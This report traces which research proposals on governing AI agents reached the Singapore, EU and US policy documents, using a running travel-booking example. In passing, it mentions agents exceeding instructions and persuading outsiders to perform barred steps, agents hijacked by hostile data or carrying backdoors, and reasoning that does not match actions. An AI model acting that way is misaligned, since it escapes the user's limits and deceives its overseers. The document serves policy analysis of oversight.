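# Which research proposals for governing AI agents reached government and company policy, 2024 to 2026

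## What was proposed, and what counts as uptake

An AI agent is a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, combined with tools that let it take several steps and change things outside itself. If someone asks for a long weekend in Lisbon for under 900 euros, a chatbot can list flights, while an agent can search airline sites, compare hotels, fill in the booking forms, pay with the person's card and email the itinerary to a friend. The payment and the email affect other people, and neither is easy to undo.

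The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the business that puts it to use, here perhaps a travel app, and the user is the traveller. Since late 2023, researchers and AI developers have proposed ways to control these systems, such as asking the user before paying, giving the agent an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person, and keeping a record of what it did. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have since taken up some of these proposals. A proposal counts as taken up if it appears in an official document, a standard or a company rule, whether as a passing mention, a duty backed by fines, or something in between.

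### Three papers and their ideas

In December 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a white paper on agents. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, started from a purchase that goes wrong. A user asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, the user could have kept the purchasing power, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. The authors wanted at least one person or company to answer for every uncompensated direct harm, and they thought this would work only if society first agreed on what a prudent developer, deployer and user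 should do. They offered seven practices as raw material for that agreement. Applied to the Lisbon trip, they come to this:

- Evaluating suitability for the task. Before launch the travel app tests whether the agent gets bookings right, one subtask at a time and then from end to end. Small error rates add up: if each of twenty steps succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, about one trip in three goes wrong somewhere.
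- Constraining what the agent can do and requiring approval. It cannot pay until the traveller says yes, and some actions stay out of its reach altogether.
- Setting default behaviours. Without instructions to the contrary it assumes that people would rather not spend their money, and it asks when the request is unclear.
- Making its activity legible. The traveller can look at the agent's reasoning and at a ledger of its actions.
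- Automatic monitoring. A second AI system reads along, faster than any person could, and flags a hotel that does not fit the request.
- Attributability. The agent carries an identifier, and the airline can demand to see it before selling a ticket.
- Interruptibility. The traveller can stop the agent halfway, and it has a fallback ready, such as a message to the hotel that the booking may not go ahead.

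Shavit and colleagues attached open questions to each of their seven practices, and according to the abstract on OpenAI's page, people must settle these before anyone can codify the practices. OpenAI offered research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 alongside the paper. They also warned that the seven practices would not be enough even for the systems that existed then, and they left out protection against attackers who hijack an agent, although they expected that to be a serious problem. They did not claim to have invented much. Companies already used many of the practices in some form, and Shavit and colleagues describe human approval as a standard way to limit bad failures.

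"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" treats being "agentic" as a matter of degree and draws no line between agents and other AI systems. The degree depends on how hard a system's goals are, how complicated its surroundings are, how well it copes with surprises and how much it does without help. A travel assistant that pays without asking scores higher on the last factor than one that stops at the checkout. This definition suits researchers but is awkward for legislators, who have to know whether a given product falls under a rule.

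Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, led the other two papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined three measures that could help regulators, businesses and the public find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

An agent identifier shows the airline that software is making the booking. It may reveal only that some agent is involved, or it may identify a particular agent and carry an "agent card" listing, for instance, its permissions, its test results and the people behind it. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen. A payment above some amount could be held until the deployer confirms that the traveller wants it, much as banks hold suspicious transfers. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs, so that somebody can work out afterwards why the agent booked a room in the wrong city.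 Monitoring and logging are separate proposals, since a filter in a messaging app can delete a harmful message at once without anyone storing the conversation. Business customers worried about confidentiality may accept the filter but refuse the logs.

The paper describes versions of each measure from light to intrusive and suggests collecting more information as the risk rises. It also raises a concern about surveillance, because if agents do a large share of people's errands, records about agents are records about people. It acknowledges that the measures work best where a deployer runs the agent, because the deployer already sees everything going in and out. When someone downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, there is no deployer to do the logging. Companies that rent out computing power might notice very large operations of this kind, but nobody is likely to notice an agent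 on a single laptop. For these reasons, the paper presents the measures as options for further study and does not call for immediate adoption, a reservation that is easily lost when an idea moves into a policy document.

A year later, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted attention from the agent to its surroundings in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compared this to road safety, where traffic lights, roundabouts and emergency lanes help prevent accidents, as driver training does. They used "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with others. They described nine kinds, grouped under three functions.

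| Function | Kind of infrastructure | What it would do for the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Ties the agent to the traveller or another legal person, not necessarily in public view |
| Attribution | Certification | Backs up a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Label this running copy of the agent and can carry the certificates and the bound identity |
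| Interaction | Agent channels | Give agents their own entrance to the airline's service, which the airline can close in an emergency while people go on booking |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Detect a doubtful payment and give someone the means to refuse it |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Lets the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent exchange messages under common rules |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Hold the deposit in escrow until the hotel has confirmed |
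| Response | Incident reporting | Lets the hotel, or another agent, report a fraudulent booking |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void the ticket or reverse the payment |

Chan and colleagues observed in 2025 that an oversight layer or a rollback helps even if few others have one, while an identifier is useful only if a service such as an airline recognises it, and a communication protocol only if both sides use it. A travel app can therefore follow a regulator's advice to ask before paying within a month, but advice to use identifiers has little effect until somebody issues them and somebody else checks them. Commercial interests also affect uptake. Chan and colleagues expected demand for oversight layers because they make agents more usable, but doubted that AI companies would always want to let users limit activity that earns the company money. They expected merchants to resist rollbacks because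 it is hard to plan stock without knowing which sales will stand.

The three papers come from a small circle of researchers. Chan, Kevin Wei, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung co-wrote both later papers. The OpenAI paper cites earlier work by Chan, and the 2025 paper cites the OpenAI paper. The same idea could therefore reach an official under several authors' names, which makes it hard to credit any one paper.

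### Kinds of document and their force

A request for information is a formal call by a US agency for public comment, such as the one on agents from NIST, the US standards institute. It creates no duty. An agency that asks whether booking agents should carry identifiers has raised the idea but may well not act on it. A concept paper is more detailed but no more binding. In it, an agency outlines a project it is considering and asks readers whether the plan makes sense.

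A voluntary framework is official advice, such as the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's regulator IMDA published in January 2026. A travel app that ignores such advice breaks no law by doing so, but the advice can still gain legal weight. Shavit and colleagues hoped that agreed best practices could provide a foundation for the legal standard of care, which is what a court expects of a reasonable and prudent party, and could inform contracts and insurance. If the Lisbon agent spends 4,000 euros and the traveller sues, official advice that every deployer should ask before paying would help the traveller's lawyer.

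Technical standards specify details such as which field of a message holds the identifier, how long a log must be kept, and what a test has to include. Standards bodies write them, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them unless a contract or a law refers to them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement once the standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who wants to show otherwise then has the burden of proof. A code of practice does not create this presumption, even where the European Commission presents it as a comparable tool.

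A statute binds everyone it covers, but sometimes only after a delay. EU legislation "enters into force" on one date and "applies" on another, and a regulator can enforce a duty only from the date it applies (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Confusing the two dates is probably the most common way to overstate how much European law already requires of AI companies.

Company rules work differently because the company controls the software. If the travel app's owner decides that no agent may pay until the user taps a button, programmers can quickly enforce that for every customer. The owner can withdraw the rule just as quickly. OpenAI describes its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which sets out its procedures for tracking catastrophic risks from its models, as "a living document", and the phrase fits company rules generally. Cost also puts pressure on these rules. Shavit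 and colleagues estimated that using the same model to check everything an agent writes could double the computing bill, which gives a deployer competing on price a reason to check less.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, published in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence. An "SI agent" in an agency paper is therefore an AI agent, and the term doesn't imply that it outperforms people. Both terms will remain in use for some time, because agencies need not alter regulations, contracts or historical documents from before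 the order, and the wording of statutes is unchanged. The order also gave the president's science adviser sixty days to propose a new legal definition, and Congress could one day adopt a different meaning.

### Five degrees of uptake

The kind of document an idea appears in doesn't determine its degree of uptake, because a statute can mention an idea in passing while a voluntary framework describes it in full detail. Invented documents about the Lisbon trip illustrate the five degrees for one proposal, the agent identifier.

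| Degree | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The idea appears as a question, an option or an illustration | An agency asks the public whether booking agents should carry identifiers |
| Recommended | The issuer advises someone to adopt it | A regulator advises travel apps to give each agent an identifier |
| Specified | The issuer fixes the details closely enough for an engineer to build it and an auditor to check it | A standards body settles where in the booking request the identifier goes, who signs it and how to revoke it |
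| Required | Someone has a duty to do it, under a law, a contract or a company's own rules | An airline's terms of use forbid bookings by agents without an identifier |
| Enforced | Someone checks, and a breach has a cost | The airline's server rejects the request, or an authority fines the travel app |

Each degree of uptake applies to one idea in one document. Averaging across documents would be misleading, since one airline may enforce identifiers while every government has only named them. An idea counts as "required", not "enforced", if a regulator could fine someone but never has. A statutory duty that applies from a future date also counts as "required", with the date attached.

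Ideas also don't always move through the degrees of uptake in order. A standards body can specify an identifier in full without anyone being required to use it. Legislators can also impose a requirement that has no specification, which leaves the companies it covers to guess what will satisfy it.

Documents also tend to adopt the part of a proposal that is easiest to implement. Shavit and colleagues proposed that users approve important actions, but they also asked how a deployer could give users enough context to judge those actions, and whether high-stakes approvals need a minimum review time to keep them from becoming a rubber stamp. A rule that only requires a tap on "Confirm" before a payment adopts human approval but leaves out these harder questions.

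### The law that was already there

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, more than two years before the OpenAI white paper. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk, banned a few uses, and put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Those duties included human oversight and automatic logging of events, two ideas that researchers later proposed specifically for agents. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states sit, later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. When a European official writes that a person must oversee an agent, the Act is therefore a more likely source than any of the papers.

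The Act's oversight and logging duties apply to systems that count as high-risk. Annex III lists areas such as recruitment, credit checks, life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure, policing and migration. Annex I covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices, toys and lifts. Holiday bookings are in neither annex, so these duties would not apply to the Lisbon agent. They would apply if a company used a similar agent to screen job applicants. The travel app does have to meet the lighter transparency duties, which require that people be told they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that identifiers could help companies do this.

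The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, as Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) recounts, the Commission proposed to amend the Act, and the Parliament and the Council agreed on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI. It dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The main dates are now these:

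- 2 February 2025: the bans apply, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
- 2 August 2025: providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2026: the transparency duties apply, with a short grace period for marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market.
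- 2 December 2027: the high-risk duties, including oversight and logging, apply to the uses in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned.
- 2 August 2028: the same duties apply to AI in the products under Annex I, a delay of twelve months.

The delay arose because the requirements were set before the standards for meeting them were ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the others. Many member states were also late in setting up enforcement authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to prove adequate human oversight in August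 2026 with no agreed definition of it and, in some countries, no regulator to assess it.

Legislators postponed the duties but did not remove them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates apply even if the standards are not ready, so the same problem could return in December 2027. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

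A transitional rule further limits the duties by exempting high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties apply to them, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, this test applies to each type and model of system. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, sometimes several times a year. Whether that counts as a significant design change will determine how many of the agents already used in recruitment or credit scoring ever come under the oversight and logging duties.

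## How to tell whether a paper influenced an official document

Several official documents on AI agents contain ideas that Shavit, Chan and their colleagues had published a year or two earlier. The ideas may have come from those papers, or two groups facing the same problem may have reached the same answer independently. For example, anyone who lets software spend money will soon think of asking the owner first, and banks were checking unusual payments with their customers long before AI agents could make purchases.

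A paper influenced a document if the document would have read differently without it. Nobody can observe what officials would have written without the paper, so any claim of influence rests on indirect evidence. The most useful evidence is citations, people who worked on both texts, and distinctive wording that appears in both.

### Three tests and a rival explanation

A citation is the easiest trace to find. It proves that somebody on the drafting team knew the source, and its position shows which sentence the source supports. "Adapted from" indicates borrowing, while "see" may only point to further reading. Somebody may have compiled the reference list after the text was finished, and officials also add citations to support decisions they have already made. A missing citation is weak evidence that a paper had no influence, because many agencies cite only laws and their own publications.

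People can also bring ideas into an official document without a citation, as when a researcher takes a job at an agency or an expert sits on a working group that advises both sides. Such a link is evidence of influence only if the dates fit. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, but he had left OpenAI in 2021, well before the company published its white paper on agents. Even when the dates fit, a person's career shows only what they could have contributed.

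Wording shared by a paper and a policy document is good evidence of influence only if it is unusual. Two writers rarely independently coin the same term or put the same peculiar list in the same order. The phrase "human oversight" is not good evidence, because the European Commission was already using it in 2021.

When an official document matches a paper, the idea may instead have come from older law or ordinary security practice. Oversight and logging could have come from the EU's AI Act. Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, dates from computer security research of the 1970s, so an official could recommend it for agents without having read any paper about them. This alternative explanation is strongest when the agency that issued the document also wrote the older text.

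All three tests rely on published text and public careers, so they miss phone calls, early drafts, and ideas that officials read about and rejected. They also can't show whether an idea would have reached the document without the paper, since another paper or a bank's compliance officer might have supplied it a month later. Drafts from before and after officials read the paper would come closer to proof, as would the officials' own accounts. Without those, influence is likely if the document cites the paper beside a matching idea, but a resemblance alone leaves the question open.

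### Where the Singapore framework came from

Singapore's framework suits the citation test because its drafters used footnotes throughout. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that want to deploy agents responsibly. Version 1.0 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives organisations that build or buy agents advice under four headings: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

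IMDA presents the text as an extension of its 2020 general AI framework, which already asked companies to choose between involving a person in each decision, having a person supervise, and involving no one, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. IMDA was writing about degrees of human involvement almost four years before OpenAI's white paper.

Version 1.0 has 25 footnotes and a list of 35 further resources at the back. Some sources appear more than once. The breakdown below groups them by the kind of organisation behind each one.

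| Kind of source | Footnotes | Resource list |
|---|---|---|
| Technology firms and other companies | 8 | 13 |
| Consultancies | 3 | 6 |
| Non-profit and industry bodies | 7 | 8 |
| Singapore government | 3 | 4 |
| Universities | 1 | 1 |
| International expert report | 1 | 0 |
| Press and magazines | 0 | 2 |
| Government together with a company or non-profit | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Companies and consultancies account for 30 of the 60 entries, including four from McKinsey. The table probably understates industry's role, because several of the non-profits, such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the OpenID Foundation, have many member companies. The two university entries are an essay on autonomy from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute and a Carnegie Mellon paper on who does what in AI governance.

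The wording of the credits supports the same conclusion. In four footnotes, IMDA says it adapted text from two Singapore agencies (the Cyber Security Agency and GovTech), Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. It introduces every other source with "see" or points to it for examples. This fits IMDA's account that it worked with government agencies and leading companies to collate current best practices. Research can still influence a document written this way, but it may first have to become company practice, and the footnote then cites the company. OpenAI's white paper is hard to classify because it is itself a company document.

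### Five levels of autonomy become four

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington, is the clearest example of research reaching IMDA's framework. The researchers argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose how much an agent does without help even when its abilities and setting are fixed. They describe five levels of autonomy, based on the user's role. IMDA cites the web edition, published by Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute, in the sentence that introduces its own list of four levels.

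| User's role in Feng and colleagues | Arrangement in IMDA | When a person must approve, according to IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | Every step |
| Collaborator | Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as any payment; the person can also take over or pause the agent |
| Consultant | None | |
| Approver | Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
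| Observer | Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions afterwards |

The framework's list has nearly the same names as the essay's, in the same order, with a footnote citing the essay. The essay came out in mid-2025, some months before the framework. The citation and wording indicate that the essay influenced the framework.

IMDA does not explain why it dropped the consultant, but the right-hand column suggests a reason. IMDA's four levels form a scale of how often a person must give approval, whereas a consultant gives an opinion. The Lisbon agent is consulting if it asks whether the traveller would prefer a river view or a shorter walk to the station, and seeking permission if it asks whether it may pay 640 euros. The first question does not fit naturally on a scale of permissions. The framework does include consultation elsewhere, as a sample technical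 control in which developers prompt an agent to summarise its understanding of the task and request clarification before it proceeds.

IMDA also uses the levels for a different purpose. Feng and colleagues addressed developers choosing a design, while IMDA addresses organisations assessing a risk. It lists autonomy among the factors that make errors more likely, because an agent that plans its own workflow is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure.

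Other resemblances between the two texts are weaker evidence. The Feng abstract opens by calling autonomy a "double-edged sword", and IMDA's summary uses the same metaphor for agents' access to data and their power to change things. The phrase is so common that the match is probably a coincidence. Both texts also distinguish what an agent can do from how freely it decides, but IMDA credits that distinction to a World Economic Forum report. A reader who relied on resemblance alone would wrongly credit the Feng paper.

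IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its "action-space". Shavit and colleagues used the same term in 2023, in the heading of their section on restricting agents and requiring approval. This match is also weak evidence of influence, because the term is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, and anyone with technical training might have used it.

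### The papers missing from the footnotes

IMDA cites neither Shavit and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues in version 1.0, although its advice covers approval before irreversible actions, identities for agents, and logs. IMDA may have taken these ideas from an intermediate source, such as the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 review of the research by a large group of experts. But IMDA cites the report only for the features that agents have in common, such as planning over several steps, so that citation doesn't account for the framework's governance advice.

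Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society groups, is a better candidate. IMDA cites its 2025 report on detecting agent failures when listing the actions that need a person's approval. It also cites an OpenID Foundation paper for the weaknesses of today's identity systems. Research on agents could have reached these passages through those two documents, so their reference lists matter more here than IMDA's own. The framework also has one link through shared people. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote a discussion paper on securing agents with FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, and IMDA cites that paper for its list of the parties involved in building and running an agent.

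Version 1.0 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) ended with a call for feedback and case studies. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The new version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It has fourteen case studies from other organisations, including the bank OCBC, the Chinese technology company Tencent, Google and GovTech, plus IMDA's own case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run through chat apps. IMDA also added risks that arise when several agents work together, a preference for hard technical limits over written instructions to the agent, and ways to notice when people approve requests without reading them.

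The revision also cites more research. IMDA now cites the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on how groups of agents fail, and an academic article on how pricing algorithms can end up colluding. It cites an Anthropic study for the warning that a model's written reasoning may not be a faithful account of its actions. The description of an agent is now credited as "adapted from" the International AI Safety Report, where the earlier version said "see". Neither Shavit and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues appear in the first 27 footnotes, which cover the chapters on risk, identity and human oversight. The four levels of human involvement remain, still credited to the Knight Institute, with one phrase changed. The person at the lowest level now "reviews" each action where before they "directed" it, which makes that person even less of an operator.

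Some of the additions resemble the older papers. Shavit and colleagues asked whether high-stakes approvals need a minimum review time. IMDA now suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the agent, because very quick answers and very few refusals may both be signs of rubber-stamping. But there is a strong case that the idea came from elsewhere. IMDA attributes the changes in general to company feedback, and measuring how fast staff work through a queue is ordinary management. People outside research also contributed to the revision. Rajesh Sreenivasan, who heads the technology practice at the law firm Rajah & Tann, contributed some of the additions, according to the firm's own note, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

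The case studies include examples of how companies can reach ideas similar to a paper's on their own. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, describes replacing its IT help desk with an agent. It scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, then set the agent's freedom accordingly. The reasoning is similar to that of Shavit and colleagues, but Dayos could easily have worked it out alone. The drug company MSD describes its own five levels of agency. Having the same number of levels as Feng is not evidence of borrowing, and MSD's levels differ from Feng's because they depend on several factors at once, such as the agent's permissions and the data it can reach.

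### The American request for information

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on AI standards and testing, asked the public about agent security two weeks before the Davos launch. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 8 January, with replies due by 9 March. The request covered only the security of agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It named three sources of danger: attackers who feed an agent hostile data, models with hidden backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

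Citations are almost no help here. All seven footnotes point to NIST's own work, from a CAISI blog post on hijacking agents to the institute's catalogue of security controls. Yet the officials clearly read more widely, because the newer defences they mention include "instruction hierarchy", a term from the title of a 2024 paper by OpenAI researchers about training a model to rank its instructions by who issued them. NIST used the term without citing the paper, so its failure to mention Shavit or Chan doesn't show whether anyone at CAISI had read them.

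The remaining evidence is the wording, and three of the questions resemble the papers. NIST lists "approvals for consequential actions" as an example of human oversight, next to controls on sensitive data and network access. The idea matches Shavit and colleagues' second practice, but it is also common in banking and software, and the phrase is not distinctive, so this resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

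The question about reversing actions is a somewhat better match. NIST asks how far developers already use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for an agent's unwanted actions, and a year earlier Chan and colleagues had included rollbacks among their nine kinds of infrastructure. But "rollback" is an old database term for cancelling a half-finished transaction, so NIST could have taken it from elsewhere. The rest of the question, which mentions "trajectories" of actions, uses machine-learning language and doesn't match anything specific in the 2025 paper.

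Agent traffic is the closest parallel. NIST asks whether agents are already widespread on the open internet and how anyone could track the volume of their traffic over time. Security guidance usually concerns an organisation's own systems, whereas a count of agents across the whole internet serves the public or a regulator. The purpose of the 2024 visibility paper by Chan and colleagues was to find out where agents are used and by whom. Here too, NIST's question could also have a more ordinary source, since companies that protect websites have counted bots for years.

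The structure of the request also suggests influence. One of its five groups of questions covers the environment in which agents act, including how to modify it and how agents deal with outsiders, such as other agents or people who are not using them. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper likewise shifted the focus from the agent to its surroundings. This resemblance is looser than a shared term, but it extends over a whole group of questions. Older security practice explains only part of it, since that practice commonly uses sandboxes and restricted networks to change a program's environment, but rules for dealing with strangers' agents are less familiar.

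NIST asked respondents with little time to concentrate on nine of these questions. The questions that cover approvals and rollbacks were among the nine and the one on traffic was not, but all three ideas count as "named".

The people test turns up Peter Cihon, a senior advisor at CAISI, whom the notice lists as the contact for questions. He also co-wrote NIST's analysis of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), so there is some continuity between the people who asked the questions and those who summarised the answers. But none of the five people who wrote the analysis wrote any of the three papers, and a contact person may not have drafted the questions. If a CAISI official had published on the oversight of agents before joining, the agency would very likely have known the debate, and it would be less plausible that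 officials arrived at approvals and rollbacks entirely unaided. That still would not show which text suggested a given phrase, and an official who already held these views might have learned them from the same older sources as Shavit and Chan.

### What the commenters asked for

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments in their survey of the filings, *Securing AI Agent Systems*, published by the Tech Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Amazon's comment is number 532 in the public file, which suggests that there were several hundred submissions and that most were short, off topic or duplicates.

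Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement among commenters that agents bring security threats that other software does not, and that worries about these threats are slowing adoption. Commenters also largely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted government to provide implementation guidance, help with sharing information and support for standards.

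By the think tank's reading, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents rather than create a separate one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, several trade associations and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology all took this position. This matters for the rival explanation because, if NIST follows the advice, its guidance on agents will be based on its own older documents, whatever research its staff have read.

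The agreement is weaker evidence of independent opinion than it looks. NIST described its existing publications at length before asking which guidelines were most relevant, so the most common answer was close to what NIST had already described. Companies that already comply with a framework also save money if the new rules resemble it. Several firms had a further interest because they had proposed their own designs for agent identity as the foundation. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect whichever design NIST chooses to become the default that everyone else has to build against, even if the standard is voluntary.

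Four of the filers make a useful comparison, because they come from different parts of the debate.

- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted a new definition of a security incident. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, it and Microsoft both argued that the current definitions, in the federal information security law and in NIST's guide to incident response, do not fit an agent that causes harm while using access it legitimately has. In the Lisbon case nobody broke in. The traveller gave the agent the card.
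- The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logging in to one service with an account from another, was among the many filers that wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity and limited authority. It also wanted signed metadata, so that a recipient can check where information came from.
- The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, took a broader view. Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* draws on its research into incidents with agents and into legal and institutional ways of keeping people in control, and connects the security of AI with the resilience of society.
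- The Computing Research Association and its Computing Community Consortium, which represent academic computer scientists, filed jointly. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, they asked for research: whether established techniques such as fuzz testing, which bombards a program with random input, still work on autonomous agents, and which guardrails are effective. They also stressed the value of keeping a person in the loop.

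The groups named many of the same dangers and differed mostly on what NIST should do next, with each asking for something close to its own work. Both the academics and the OpenID Foundation were concerned with how people give their credentials to agents, and another NIST centre has published a concept paper on that subject. The academics also asked who is accountable when security fails, which was the starting point of the OpenAI white paper.

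Two of these filers also have direct or indirect links to Singapore's framework. IMDA cites the OpenID Foundation's paper on agent identity, and the foundation also has a request on file in Washington. Its claim to influence is therefore better documented than Shavit's or Chan's in either country. The Future of Life Institute reports that it belongs to a World Economic Forum working group on governing agents, and IMDA's footnotes cite the Forum's report on agents three times. The membership does not prove that the institute influenced that report, but footnotes never record this kind of connection.

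Researchers used NIST's request to put their work directly into the official file. The filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam list include comments from Princeton, Johns Hopkins and the Wharton School, and an MIT group attached its paper, a 2025 index of AI agents. Because every proposal in the file now has a date and a named sender, NIST's next documents will be easier to trace than the request itself. Wallsten and Oh Lam name only Anthropic and Microsoft as wanting a new definition of an incident, so if NIST adopts one that covers agents acting within their permissions, those two companies will have a strong claim to have prompted it. Least privilege will be harder to trace. Booz Allen, Autodesk, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat and Splunk all recommended it, and NIST had already mentioned it in its own notice, so if it appears in the guidance, nobody will be able to say whose comment put it there.

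## Human approval for consequential actions

Suppose the Lisbon agent has put flights and three nights near the river into its basket, for 640 euros in all. It shows the traveller the total and does nothing more until the traveller says yes. Human approval means that the agent describes an action and takes it only if a person then agrees, so it does not act if no answer comes.

Official documents often group approval with weaker measures under "human oversight". The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when nobody responds. An agent that needs approval has to wait. If an employee of the travel app is only monitoring bookings on a screen, and is at lunch when the agent books the wrong month, the booking goes through. A stop button lets the traveller interrupt, but only if they notice the problem in the second or two that a card payment takes. An emailed receipt arrives only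 after the payment.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) divide the oversight of agents into auditing after the fact, real-time monitoring and steering, and argue that agents need more than a "human in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves the agent's actions, but people also use it for someone who only watches, so a document that calls for a human in the loop may not be calling for human approval.

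Approvals also vary in scope. The traveller can approve a single payment, every payment under 50 euros, or a whole itinerary with a budget. A broader approval saves time and leaves more decisions to the agent, and most arguments about approval since 2023 have been about how broad it may be.

### The proposal of 2023

Shavit and colleagues wanted human approval for decisions too important to hand over to an agent if there is even a small chance of error, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction. As long as testing could not reliably predict how an agent would behave, they argued, deployers and users might have to rely on approval to keep it within bounds. They thought it might be prudent to keep agents away from weapons altogether. They also suggested that an agent could "time out" at intervals until a person reviewed it and let it continue, in case somebody had left it running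 by accident.

They conceded that requiring approval has drawbacks besides the difficulty of giving users enough context. People with many requests to answer must decide quickly and so think less about each one. Restrictions also make the agent less useful. An agent barred from a certain step might even email an outsider and persuade them to take it, so deployers would need to confine agents to channels they monitor.

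For less serious actions, Shavit and colleagues suggested a ledger that the user can read afterwards. A ledger can cover far more actions than approval can without slowing the agent much, but they said that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse. As a rough rule, deployers can require approval for actions that nobody can undo and record the rest.

The white paper doesn't list triggers for approval or specify any amounts. It leaves open whether the need for approval should depend on how reliable the model has proved at a task, and whether some steps, such as forming a legal contract, should always need a person's consent. It also notes, citing Crootof and others, that a person in the loop can do more than catch errors, for example by making it clear who is liable. A deployer who wants clear liability might keep approval even if the reviewers caught almost no errors.

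### Singapore's four triggers

Singapore's framework comes closer to specifying when a company should seek human approval. IMDA listed four kinds of checkpoint in January 2026 and kept all four in the May revision.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | What the software has to know |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in healthcare or law; actions that may create liability | How much harm a mistake would do in this setting |
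| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments | Which tools make changes that nobody can undo |
| Atypical | Opening a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | What the agent normally does |
| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user has set | The user's limit |

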